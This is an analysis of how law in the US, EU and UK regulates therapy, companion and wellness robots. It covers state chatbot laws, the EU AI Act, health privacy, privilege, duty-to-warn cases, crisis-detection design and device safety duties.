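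New York's new law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, and expressly covers systems that communicate through sound. Among other restrictions, a chatbot may not suggest to minors that it has a personal or professional relationship with them, ask them unprompted questions about emotions, or use information about their mental health from an earlier session. These rules would prohibit much of what a wellbeing coach does, such as greeting a teenager with "How have you been feeling?" or remembering that they were anxious about an exam last week. Penalties are up to $25,000 per violation.

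The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would cover reading aids and voice assistants as well as companions. The final text exempts some customer service and technical tools if they can't discuss anything else, but the main definition remains broad. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, says it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

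The two states also treat medical robots differently. California bars a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless it is designed to do so, regulated by the FDA as a medical device, and subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. New York's law has no such exception. A children's therapy robot that California allows as a medical device could therefore be illegal in New York because it remembers what the child said in the last session.

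According to WashU Law, more companion laws will take effect in Oregon and Washington on January 1, 2027, and in Idaho and Nebraska that July. A company selling one robot nationwide may find it simplest to follow the strictest rule on each point, though it would have to give up features that are legal in most of the country.

### Federal override

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. Intelligibberish's *After Teen Suicides, States Are Racing to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) reports that the administration objected to a Utah AI bill, but that the president's executive order on state AI laws exempts child safety. No one has tested whether that exemption would protect rules about chatbots. It would help the therapy bans less, because they also cover adults.

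An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The federal government would need to win in court or persuade Congress to act, and states were still passing these laws in October 2026. The therapy bans have a fairly strong legal basis because states have long licensed health professionals. They are more vulnerable to a free speech challenge, since a therapy robot does little except talk. A court would probably find it easier to uphold Tennessee's ban on posing as a professional than Illinois's restriction on services that "improve" mental health.

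### The EU's AI Act

The EU has no equivalent of the American laws on AI therapy, but its AI Act applies to many robots that are not medical devices. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. That duty has applied since August 2, 2026. People can see that a tabletop robot is a machine, but they may not know whether a person is speaking through it, as researchers have done in some experiments. A short spoken notice would make this clear.

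Article 5 has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2, 2025. A system may not use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a choice that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

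A robot that persuaded a woman with dementia to stop letting her family visit could well break the second ban, but one that flattered its owner into talking for another ten minutes probably wouldn't break either ban. Cases between these extremes will be hard to prove, because a regulator would have to connect the robot's behaviour to significant harm. According to the Act's recitals, the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment.

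The Act's rules on emotion recognition could cause robot makers more immediate trouble. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In one study at a university, Pepper's software estimated students' moods from their faces, and in another, VITA did much the same with employees of a technology company. Both studies took place in the UK, where the Act doesn't apply. A company that sold either robot to EU employers or universities with that feature switched on would probably break the law.

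The exception for medical reasons gives robots certified as medical devices an advantage. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines interpret it as covering therapeutic uses of certified medical devices but not general monitoring of stress at work. So an employer could more easily justify using a certified therapy robot that reads faces than a wellness coach that does the same thing. The maker of the coach could instead turn off the camera and rely on transcribed words, since the guidelines don't treat text as biometric data.

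The ban doesn't apply in a private home, but emotion recognition systems are generally high-risk under the AI Act, even when the product isn't a medical device. A gratitude robot that reads emotions from its owner's face could therefore have to meet the same high-risk requirements as a therapy robot. In 2026, the EU moved the date for these requirements from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Anyone who deploys such a system professionally must also tell people that it is reading their emotions.

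### Conduct rules and evidence

These laws can protect people whom medical device law does not. California's crisis rule depends on what a chatbot can do, so it covers a robot sold as "someone to talk to" even if the maker never mentions health. An owner who tells that robot about her panic attacks gets the same protection as someone who bought a robot for anxiety.

But a maker can usually comply without showing that its robot helps anyone. If it avoids the word "therapist", discloses that the robot is an AI and gives out a crisis number, it can still sell exercises that don't work. Illinois and Nevada don't require evidence either, because their bans apply to an AI therapist even if good evidence supports it.

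Utah comes closest to a test like the one in device law. AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the bill, describes a legal defence for suppliers accused of certain violations of the state's professional licensing law. To use it, a supplier must file a safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must provide for licensed therapists to take part in development, set out how the chatbot responds to immediate danger, and require regular reviews of safety and efficacy. The supplier must also test the chatbot before release to ensure it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional.

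Current robot trials fall far short of this safety standard. To meet it, a supplier would need to know how often human therapists make dangerous mistakes, then test enough conversations to show that the robot does no worse. However, the policy is optional, and filing it doesn't mean that the state has checked the evidence.

California relies on the FDA to decide which chatbots may treat children, but its law requires only that the FDA regulate the product as a device, not that the FDA has reviewed it. Paro, for example, is a regulated device that apparently reached the market without such a review. If a company managed to list a talking robot under an exempt category, it could argue that it met this part of California's condition without showing the FDA a trial.

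The states also collect much less information about harm than device regulators do. From July 2027, companion chatbot operators in California must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They do not have to estimate how many suicidal remarks their chatbots missed, so the operator of a robot that never recognised such remarks could report zero referrals, and the robot would appear safe.

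## Who must keep what a user tells the robot confidential?

A robot that listens for suicidal remarks also hears everything else its owner says. In the US, the duty to keep those conversations private depends mainly on who supplied the robot. In the EU and UK, it depends largely on what the conversations reveal about someone's health. Whether the robot is a medical device makes little difference, because device law requires makers to protect their products against hackers but doesn't impose a therapist's duty of confidentiality on them.

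### What a robot collects

In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) combined the features of five home robots on sale in early 2024 into a specification for one robot, which had visual and voice recognition, adapted to its users, mapped the home and connected to the internet. They described it to 19 Americans who owned smart home devices and had used chatbots. About half worried about the sound and video it would collect, but none mentioned that a language model trained on their conversations might repeat parts of them to someone else. The participants raised no new privacy worries when they imagined the robot as a therapist, though people would probably tell it more in that role than in any other.

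Research robots also collect a lot of data. Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes report that during the Pepper sessions at Cambridge, two cameras filmed the room, a third in the robot filmed the student's face, and a separate microphone recorded their speech. One student who knew about robotics chose their words carefully because they expected researchers to review the recordings.

A robot can also infer things that nobody told it, such as its owner's mood. Bell and colleagues argue that makers should treat an inferred emotion like any other personal data. The robot should show when it is inferring emotions and let the owner see the results, delete them and turn the feature off. They also point out that a single robot links information that separate smart devices would keep apart. It could connect a late-night conversation with who was in the room and how upset they sounded. Some of them may be guests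 or flatmates who never agreed to the robot gathering this information.

### One remark, from microphone to memory

Suppose a woman tells her tabletop robot, "I had another panic attack after Dan shouted at me." Dan is her partner. The robot sends her words to another company's language model, as VITA did with ChatGPT, and it remembers earlier sessions. In a typical design of this kind, her remark would pass through these steps:

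| Step | What it holds | Who could see or hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone and camera | Her voice, her face and the room | Anyone nearby, or a hacker who controls the robot |
| Speech recognition | A recording, then a transcript | The robot's maker, or a company that transcribes for it |
| Language model | The transcript and some earlier conversation | The model's developer, if it stores or reviews requests |
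| Stored memory | "Has panic attacks; conflict with Dan" | The maker's staff, its hosting company, and anyone who can log in to her account |
| Safety review | Conversations that software has flagged | Reviewers at the maker or the model's developer |

Three or four companies may have a copy of what a user tells a single robot. Encryption protects the text as it travels between them, but each company that processes it normally has to decrypt it first.

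She may most need privacy from Dan, who lives with her and might know her password. About half of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed worried that a shared robot would leak their information to others in the household. Health privacy laws mostly cover companies and clinics, so the robot's design has to deal with this risk, for example by keeping a separate, locked memory for each person.

### Why HIPAA depends on the supplier

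HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, and contractors that handle patient information for them. Bell and colleagues explain that it covers a robot used for health only if an organisation bound by HIPAA provides the robot, though one of their interviewees assumed that it would cover such a robot.

If the woman bought her robot from a shop, HIPAA would usually not apply to what she told it, even if the FDA had authorised the robot to treat panic disorder. If her clinic lent her the same robot and received its session records, HIPAA would bind the clinic and normally also the maker, as the clinic's contractor. The same would be true of a companion robot that was not a medical device, as long as the clinic used it in her care.

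HIPAA is also weaker than many patients expect. A clinic can use and share information for treatment, payment and running its business without asking the patient each time. The law gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which a mental health professional makes about a counselling session and keeps apart from the rest of the record. A robot's automatic transcript probably wouldn't count as psychotherapy notes, although it could reveal far more than a therapist's notes do.

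### What the FTC can do

A company that HIPAA doesn't cover is still subject to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. Two of its cases involved online mental health services that used human professionals.

In 2023, the FTC announced that BetterHelp, an online counselling company, would pay $7.8 million. The agency alleged that BetterHelp had promised to keep clients' health information private, then for advertising purposes gave Facebook, Snapchat and other companies information such as email addresses and the fact that people had sought therapy. In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Cerebral, a mental health telehealth company, alleging that its tracking tools had sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million and to stop using health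 information for most advertising.

BetterHelp's counsellors had professional duties of confidentiality, but those duties didn't stop the company from sharing what clients had told it when they signed up. No counsellor takes part in a conversation with a robot, so users depend even more on the robot maker's promises.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires some companies that HIPAA doesn't cover to tell the user and the FTC, and sometimes the media, if someone obtains identifiable health records without the user's permission. A 2024 amendment made clear that the rule includes health apps and internet-connected devices that track mental health. The rule also treats a company's own unauthorised sharing as a breach. It would probably cover a robot that records its owner's anxiety and draws on data from their watch, whether or not the robot is a medical device. It might not cover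 a companion robot that tracks nothing about health.

Bell and colleagues criticise FTC enforcement as reactive because the agency typically reaches an agreement with a company after the harm and can seek penalties only if the company breaks that agreement. This is fair criticism of the general ban on deception, but the FTC can seek penalties for a first violation of the breach rule. Some states go further. Washington requires consent for many uses of consumer health data, including inferences about mental health, and Utah restricts the sale of what users tell mental health chatbots.

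### Health data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all kinds of personal data, so a robot maker can't avoid it by calling the product a companion. The UK has kept very similar rules. Both give special protection to data about a person's physical or mental health, whether or not a medical device collected it.

The woman's remark about panic attacks is health data. A stored note that she "seems depressed" would probably be too, even though she never said so. A note that she "sounds tense today" is less clearly health data. The maker would be wise to treat all such remarks and notes as health data, because it can't know in advance which conversations will turn to illness.

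Under European privacy law, a company needs a specific legal ground to process health data. For a robot sold to consumers, this will usually be the user's explicit consent. A clinic can instead rely on a ground for healthcare, but only if the people responsible for the data have a duty of professional secrecy. This secrecy condition is the closest the law comes to requiring a therapist's confidentiality, and it depends on the clinic's staff, not on whether the robot is a medical device.

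Dan's case is harder because the woman's consent can't count as his. The GDPR doesn't apply to what she does with the robot for purely personal purposes, but it does apply to the company that stores a note about him. The company could reduce the problem by having the robot record what she feels but not other people's names.

### Whether a court could obtain the conversation

Therapists must keep what a patient tells them confidential, and privilege stops a court from forcing them to reveal it. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised this privilege in federal courts for confidential communications between patients and licensed psychotherapists during diagnosis or treatment. The patient was a police officer who had seen a licensed social worker after shooting a man. State courts have their own versions of the privilege.

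A claim that conversations with a robot are privileged would probably fail because the robot has no licence. The nearest ruling so far concerns attorney-client privilege. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge ruled that 31 documents were not privileged, although the defendant had made them with the chatbot Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers, Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) reports. One reason, according to Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), was that AI tools don't hold law licences. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) cautions that the judge applied ordinary principles of privilege and did not decide that every use of AI destroys it.

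If a court applied the same reasoning to therapy, the woman's robot transcripts could become evidence in a custody dispute with Dan. She would have a better argument for privilege if her therapist had assigned the robot and used its records in treatment. Bloomberg Government suggests that companies set up legal chatbots as agents of their lawyers, and a clinic could similarly try treating the robot as the therapist's assistant. Patients shouldn't rely on this arrangement until a court has accepted it.

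Courts can also make chatbot conversations public. In December 2026, a California judge ordered the release of a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia had sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI had wanted to keep the conversations sealed, partly on privacy grounds.

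### What device law adds

Device law mainly adds cybersecurity requirements. Since 2023, a maker that seeks FDA review of an internet-connected device has had to explain how it will find and fix security weaknesses and list the device's software components. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires protection against unauthorised access. These duties are valuable for a robot with a camera in someone's bedroom. But the American requirement covers only devices submitted for review, so a maker that sold a robot under an exemption from review, as Paro's seems to have done, would not have to meet it.

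Ordinary product law is also starting to cover security. The UK has set basic security requirements for consumer smart products since 2024, and the main duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are due to apply from December 2027. That act covers connected products that fall outside medical device law, so European buyers of companion robots should get some of the protection that device law provides.

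Security that keeps strangers out doesn't stop the maker from reading users' conversations. Device regulation could even lead to more people reading them, because one of the FDA's ideas for monitoring generative AI is to have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. Those reviews could find dangerous replies that nobody would otherwise notice, so they are probably worth some loss of privacy. The maker should remove names before the reviews and tell users that reviewers may read what they say.

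### A robot that remembers but stores nothing

Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes found that users wanted a robot coach to remember them but worried about what it would store. The conflict became clear when participants in their last study rewrote a robot's script, because the robot would have to record anything users said that the script referred to. A mindfulness coach wanted the robot to adapt to each person's strengths but collect no personal data. The researchers tried to explain why it couldn't do both, but not everyone understood.

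*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that people involved in elder care, by contrast, put privacy ahead of personalisation, because they feared data breaches and had little trust in the robot's abilities. A robot's memory can also make people more guarded. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot told participants about invented past conversations with other people. Participants revealed less to this robot than to one that shared less. One explanation the researchers suggest is that participants realised the robot might repeat their stories too.

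Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes recommend informed consent, so that users know what data the robot collects, why, how it stores the data and how the data changes its behaviour. Consent is necessary, but an experiment suggests it isn't enough. For *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) showed 200 people videos of a robot that analysed a client's activity tracker and calendar before a session with a human coach. The robot inferred from the client's heart rate and a calendar entry marked "date night" that the client might have been intimate with someone.

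| What the robot did | Average privacy rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Explained little, didn't ask permission, volunteered information | 2.8 |
| Explained more, didn't ask permission, waited for questions | 2.9 |
| Explained little, asked permission, waited for questions | 4.2 |
| Explained more, asked permission, volunteered information | 4.8 |

Asking permission made a large difference. Explaining more without asking permission made almost no difference, even though the robot that did this also spoke only when asked, which the researchers had expected to help. The participants only watched an animated robot handle somebody else's data, and few real coaches would discuss a client's sex life, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. But the result makes sense, because knowing that a robot will tell your coach something embarrassing is little comfort if you can't stop it.

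A robot could therefore ask "May I remember this?" instead of relying on a form its owner signed months earlier. It would be best to ask at the end of a session, so that the question doesn't interrupt someone in distress, such as a user having a panic attack.

Local processing would solve much of the problem. If speech recognition, the language model and the memory all run inside the robot, the outside companies in the example never receive the woman's remark. This wouldn't protect her from Dan or a thief, or from a court order for the robot itself. The robot might also have to use a smaller model that detects danger less reliably, and the maker couldn't review conversations for safety. For a gratitude coach, the added privacy seems worth these drawbacks. If the robot treats depression, a clinic may have good reason to receive some information, and the patient could agree in advance to what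 it receives.

A robot could keep detailed records only briefly and still remember enough to be useful. It could delete recordings once it has transcribed them, delete transcripts after a few days, and keep only a short summary that the owner can read and edit. One of the Cambridge coaches similarly suggested that the robot could remember which topics a session had covered but mention what the person said about them only if the person raised it. A note such as "practising slow breathing before work" would let the robot continue where it left off and would reveal little to anyone else.

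Deleted conversations may survive in backups, and a court can order a company to keep data it would normally delete. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case, including ones that users had deleted. That duty lasted several months. Deletion also becomes much harder once a company has trained a model on the data. *Who Owns The Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that the GDPR's right to erasure may be impossible to fulfil in some AI systems. The simplest solution is for makers not to train models on these conversations unless users have separately agreed.

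For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and had used language models for support, and found that they often took charge of their own privacy. Someone who types can leave out a name, but it is much harder to be careful around a microphone that also hears the rest of the household, so a robot's maker should bear more of the responsibility.

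### Robots provided by an employer

Participants in the *Who Owns The Robot?* workshops cared a great deal about who would control the data. In a group of four academics, participants said they wouldn't use a wellbeing robot if their employer could see the data. They expected to feel watched, and feared that an employer might require them to use the robot and "perform a type of wellness". Some also thought the robot could be used to silence complaints. In the workshops, people seemed to trust a healthcare provider more. The study had only 22 participants across three workshops, so it can't show how common these worries are. They are reasonable, though, because an employee might tell the robot that their manager is causing their anxiety and not want the manager to find out.

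European law gives employees fairly strong privacy protection. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and regulators doubt that employees are usually free to refuse their employer. An employer would therefore struggle to justify reading employees' conversations with a wellbeing robot, even if every employee had signed a consent form.

In the United States, protection depends more on how the employer arranges the programme. HIPAA will usually apply if the robot comes through the company's health plan, but usually not if the company buys one for the break room. Federal disability law also requires employers to keep medical information from voluntary health programmes confidential. That rule would probably cover a robot that asks staff to complete a depression questionnaire, but might not cover one that asks about their week.

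The employer should pay for the robot but not receive any conversations, mood estimates or list of users. A count of sessions is enough to show whether anyone uses it. Even averages can identify people in a small team. If five people share a robot and their average mood drops in the week that one of them gets divorced, anyone who sees the average can guess why.

### When a therapist must speak

Human therapists can't promise complete secrecy. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Fortune (2026) reports that most US states now recognise some version of this duty. British professionals may generally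 break confidentiality to prevent serious harm, but the UK has no general duty like the one in *Tarasoff*.

One coach interviewed in Cambridge thought a robot might protect privacy better than a human, partly because a human coach sometimes has to pass information on. That advantage would shrink if the robot's developer had to do so too.

The developer's duty is still unsettled. The main dispute involves the shooter whose ChatGPT conversations the California judge ordered released. She killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she described gun violence. The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

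OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It denies that a chatbot developer has a psychotherapist's special duty to warn (the Chinese technology site IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*). The company says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It similarly argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned in a shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

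Lior (2026) argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that a duty to protect or warn would clarify AI companies' liability. Fortune adds that most of these companies already have systems that detect worrying conversations. A home robot's maker may know the owner's name and address, which would make a warning more useful.

The best argument against a broad duty to warn is that it would produce many false alarms. Suppose a company has a million robot users, ten of whom are dangerous. If its software detected nine of those ten but wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users, it would flag about 1,000 harmless people, and fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be dangerous. A therapist knows the patient and can ask what they meant, but a robot might mistake a television drama for a threat or attribute a visitor's words to its owner. If people expected the robot to call the police, many would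 stop telling it about violent thoughts, including those whom a conversation might have calmed.

A narrower duty would make more sense, requiring the company to act only when a member of staff has read a conversation and found a specific, credible threat to someone. A company could avoid this duty by never reviewing conversations, so it would work only if companies were also required to look for danger in them.

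If a clinic supplies the robot, the clinic's therapists keep their existing duty of confidentiality. A therapist who receives transcripts but doesn't read them might still be liable for missing a threat they should have noticed. Before the first session, the clinic should therefore decide who reads the transcripts and how soon, and tell the patient what would make a therapist break confidentiality.

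## What safety duties does a developer take on?

Suppose two companies sell the same tabletop robot, with the same language model and breathing exercises. One sells it as a prescription medical device for treating panic disorder. The other sells it as a wellness product that helps people "feel less stressed". The device company has to look for dangers before it sells the robot, record how it dealt with them, and report serious harm to a regulator afterwards. The wellness company can skip most of this work, but an injured user can still sue it.

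### One robot, two sets of duties

In the United States, the two companies' duties compare as follows:

| Duty | Medical device | Wellness product |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Necessary in practice for authorisation | Voluntary |
| Quality system | Legal requirement | Voluntary |
| Usability testing | Usually necessary for authorisation | Voluntary |
| Incident reporting | Must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA | Must report certain dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission |
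| Recalls | Must report fixes that reduce a risk to health; the FDA can order a recall | The Commission can order a recall |
| Software changes | Must assess each change, and some need new authorisation | No authorisation needed |

Device companies usually manage risk by following an international standard, ISO 14971. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and serious each harm would be, reduce the risks that are too high, and revise their estimates once people are using the product. At the FDA's November 2025 committee meeting, the agency's Pamela Scott stressed applying these principles to AI therapy devices, according to the minutes. Her examples of hazards included missing a crisis and misinterpreting symptoms. The standard is voluntary, so a company may use another method, but it would struggle to get a therapy robot authorised without analysing those hazards.

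A quality system is a set of written procedures for tasks such as designing the product, choosing suppliers and investigating complaints. The American rules have incorporated another international standard, ISO 13485, since February 2026, so device companies must follow it by law. If a user complains that the robot changed the subject when she said she was frightened, the device company has to record the complaint and decide whether to investigate, while the wellness company could treat it like any other customer complaint.

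Usability testing checks whether people can operate the robot safely. In its 2025 briefing, the FDA includes unpacking, setup and repairs in this testing, and asks makers to consider who will use the device and where. A robot for panic disorder should therefore understand people who whisper, gasp or talk over a television, and testing it with a calm volunteer in a quiet laboratory would be a poor way to check this.

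Under American incident-reporting rules, an injury is serious if it threatens someone's life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A suicide attempt after bad advice from the robot would qualify, but a user's gradual withdrawal from friends probably wouldn't. Patients and clinicians can also voluntarily report problems to the FDA, including treatment that didn't work.

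Lawmakers wrote the wellness company's reporting duty with hazards like burning batteries in mind. American consumer product law also excludes anything that is legally a medical device, while the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules on low-risk wellness products. A company whose wellness robot technically counts as a device because of its hardware might therefore not have to report to either the consumer product regulator or the FDA. The EU asks more of the wellness company. Its General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires makers of consumer products to analyse risks and report serious accidents, and its recitals mention mental health.

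A recall of a connected robot may involve only a software update. If a company that sells the robot as a medical device fixes a fault to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to tell the FDA within ten working days. A company that sells it as a wellness product could make the same fix without telling anyone.

### Standards for psychological harm

Although Ebers found no established standards for the mental health dangers of robots, the general standards don't exclude such harm. Since 2019, ISO 14971 has defined harm as injury, physical or not, or damage to health. But it has no method for estimating how likely a robot is to make someone dependent. ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, is mainly about physical hazards.

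The most relevant standard is BS 8611, a voluntary British guide to the ethical design of robots that covers psychological harm. It helps a company identify hazards more than measure them. An engineer can measure how hard a robot arm pinches and compare the result with a limit, but no standard limits how often a robot may agree with a user who wants to stop seeing friends.

### Screening users

Both companies' robots will sometimes hear a user mention suicide. To prevent this as far as possible, Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes recommend that a human assess every user before the first session and direct anyone in crisis to more suitable help. They object to having the robot handle a crisis itself, because this could endanger the user.

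The recommendation suits a study or a clinic, where someone already meets each user. A company selling to the public could do something similar by requiring a short video call before the robot starts working. If it sold 100,000 robots and each call took 15 minutes, the calls would take 25,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 15 people. That is affordable for a robot that costs several hundred dollars.

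The bigger problem is that one screening call can't protect everyone who will use the robot. Buyers who have already paid have a reason to hide their symptoms, and the company may ask less carefully to avoid giving refunds. Someone who is well at the time of the call may be suicidal months later. The call also misses other users, such as the buyer's teenage son or someone who later buys the robot second-hand. Screening is still worth doing because it could direct some very distressed people to better help, but the robot also needs a way to recognise a crisis and bring in a human.

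### Misses and false alarms

Therabot, the chatbot from the Dartmouth trial, used a program called a classifier to detect signs of a crisis and bring up options for getting help. Staff also reviewed every message so they could catch what the classifier missed. A company with thousands of robots in people's homes is unlikely to review every message, because of the cost and the loss of privacy. It has to decide how sensitive to make the classifier.

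Suppose users have 50,000 sessions a week, and 50 of these include a real sign of suicidal danger. With invented but plausible error rates, the company might face these choices:

| Detector | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% of other sessions | 45 | 5 | About 1,000 |
| Strict: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 35 | 15 | About 100 |
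| Sensitive, then the robot asks a direct question | About 40 | About 10 | About 50 |

The sensitive detector misses the fewest people, but more than 95% of its alerts would be false, and spending ten minutes on each alert would take counsellors about 174 hours a week. Brooke Trainum, a policy specialist who spoke at the FDA's meeting, said people often ignore frequent alerts, so the false alarms could cause staff to miss an emergency.

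In the last option, the robot asks the user directly whether they are thinking about suicide. If the answers confirm 90% of the real emergencies and clear 95% of the false alarms, the company in the example has about 15 hours of work a week and still catches more emergencies than it would with the strict detector. Clinicians routinely ask this question, and research has found no sign that asking it gives people the idea. But some people will hide the truth, so the robot should offer a crisis number even to those who say no.

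The company should let the robot ask users whether they are in danger even when the evidence is weak, because an unnecessary question is only awkward, while a missed emergency could be fatal. It should require much stronger evidence before the robot calls emergency services.

### Handing over to a person

Reading out a phone number is the easiest way for the company to direct a user to human help, but it leaves the most work to the user, who has to find a phone and make the call. A robot could place the call through its own speaker and keep talking with the user until someone answers. It also needs a fallback for when the internet fails, such as a small program on the robot that recognises phrases like "I want to die" and gives the number of a crisis line.

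Chase Chick, the head of Gray Sky AI, described an app to the FDA's committee in which a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. A committee member asked how to stop companies from employing too few counsellors. Chick replied that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. This is a sensible rule, because someone in danger at night needs a counsellor to respond before morning.

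The FDA would expect a company that sells its robot as a medical device to show that its whole crisis procedure works. Some states require a companion robot to have a crisis protocol, but a company that sells its robot as a wellness product wouldn't normally have to show how many emergencies its protocol misses.

### When the language model changes

Even if a company tests all of this carefully, the developer of its language model could later change the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an outside model can affect what a device refuses to do, its content policies and the format of its output. If the developer made the model refuse more conversations about self-harm, the robot might end the conversation when a user disclosed suicidal thoughts. If the output format changed, the robot's software might fail to detect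 the model's crisis warnings.

A device company normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It doesn't need one for changes that the FDA has authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks.

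For the panic disorder robot, a plan might include these terms:

- The company may install newer versions of the same language model, but may not change the exercises or the type of patient.
- Each new version must go through the same 2,000 test conversations, including 500 crises, and miss no more emergencies than the version the FDA authorised.
- The company gives the new version to 2% of users first, and can restore the old one within an hour.
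- The company tells patients and clinicians what has changed.

If the company wanted the robot to treat depression too, it would need a new submission, because that would change the robot's intended use.

It is important for developers to compare each new version of the robot with the authorised version. Ebers warns that permitted changes can accumulate until a device no longer performs as it did when reviewers certified it, and recommends regular audits. If a company compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a one-point drop in the percentage of emergencies detected each time, that percentage could fall by ten points after ten updates.

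The plan binds the robot company but not the model's developer, which could withdraw the old version before the company finishes testing the new one. A contract can delay the withdrawal, but probably not forever. The company would have more control if it downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers. Hall Render reports that the FDA is also considering master files, through which a model's developer could take part in the regulatory process without becoming responsible for a particular device. Such a file could help the FDA understand an update, but wouldn't by itself make the developer wait for the robot company's tests.

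The wellness company can accept every update on the day it arrives.

### When the company closes

In December 2024, the company Embodied told customers that their children's robots would soon stop working. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that the robot, Moxie, cost $799 and was for children aged 5 to 10. It played games, told jokes and talked with children about their interests and emotions. According to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, Embodied designed it particularly for children with special social and emotional needs and sold it only in the United States.

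Moxie needed a constant connection to Embodied's cloud service, which the company could no longer pay for after an investor withdrew. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents to expect the service to end within days. The company offered no refunds, ended all warranties, and said its terms let it stop the service without notice. It promised to delete personal data when it dissolved, but said the data would go to any buyer of the company. It also provided a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children.

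Embodied later released software that let owners run Moxie from home. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, the company told owners to install an update before the cloud servers closed, by January 30 at the latest. It offered no technical support or future patches, and referred people with questions to a Reddit forum. This was more than many failing companies do, but it left parents in charge of a talking robot that no company maintained.

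Medical device status would not have kept Embodied in business. Consumer law also offers limited help. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* describes how the FTC looked into Nest Labs in 2016 after the company cut off server support for a $300 smart home hub, then closed the case. The FTC also took no action against some companies that had cut off access to music and baseball games, partly because they had given refunds, which a bankrupt company may be unable to afford.

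Regulators should require a company to protect users in case it gets into financial trouble, especially if its robot treats patients. The company could set aside enough money to run the servers for a few months, and leave its software with a third party that could keep the robot working. A clinic that prescribes the robot should also have a plan for moving patients to other care.

### Liability in the EU

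When a company closes, injured users also have nobody to sue. While the company exists, they will soon have a stronger claim in the EU under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that the company was careless.

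The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Depression diagnosed by a doctor would count, but feeling lonelier after a month with a robot probably wouldn't.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and the needs of its intended users. The wellness company's wording therefore protects it much less than it does under device law. If users told a talking robot about their panic attacks, the company would find it hard to argue that this was unforeseeable.

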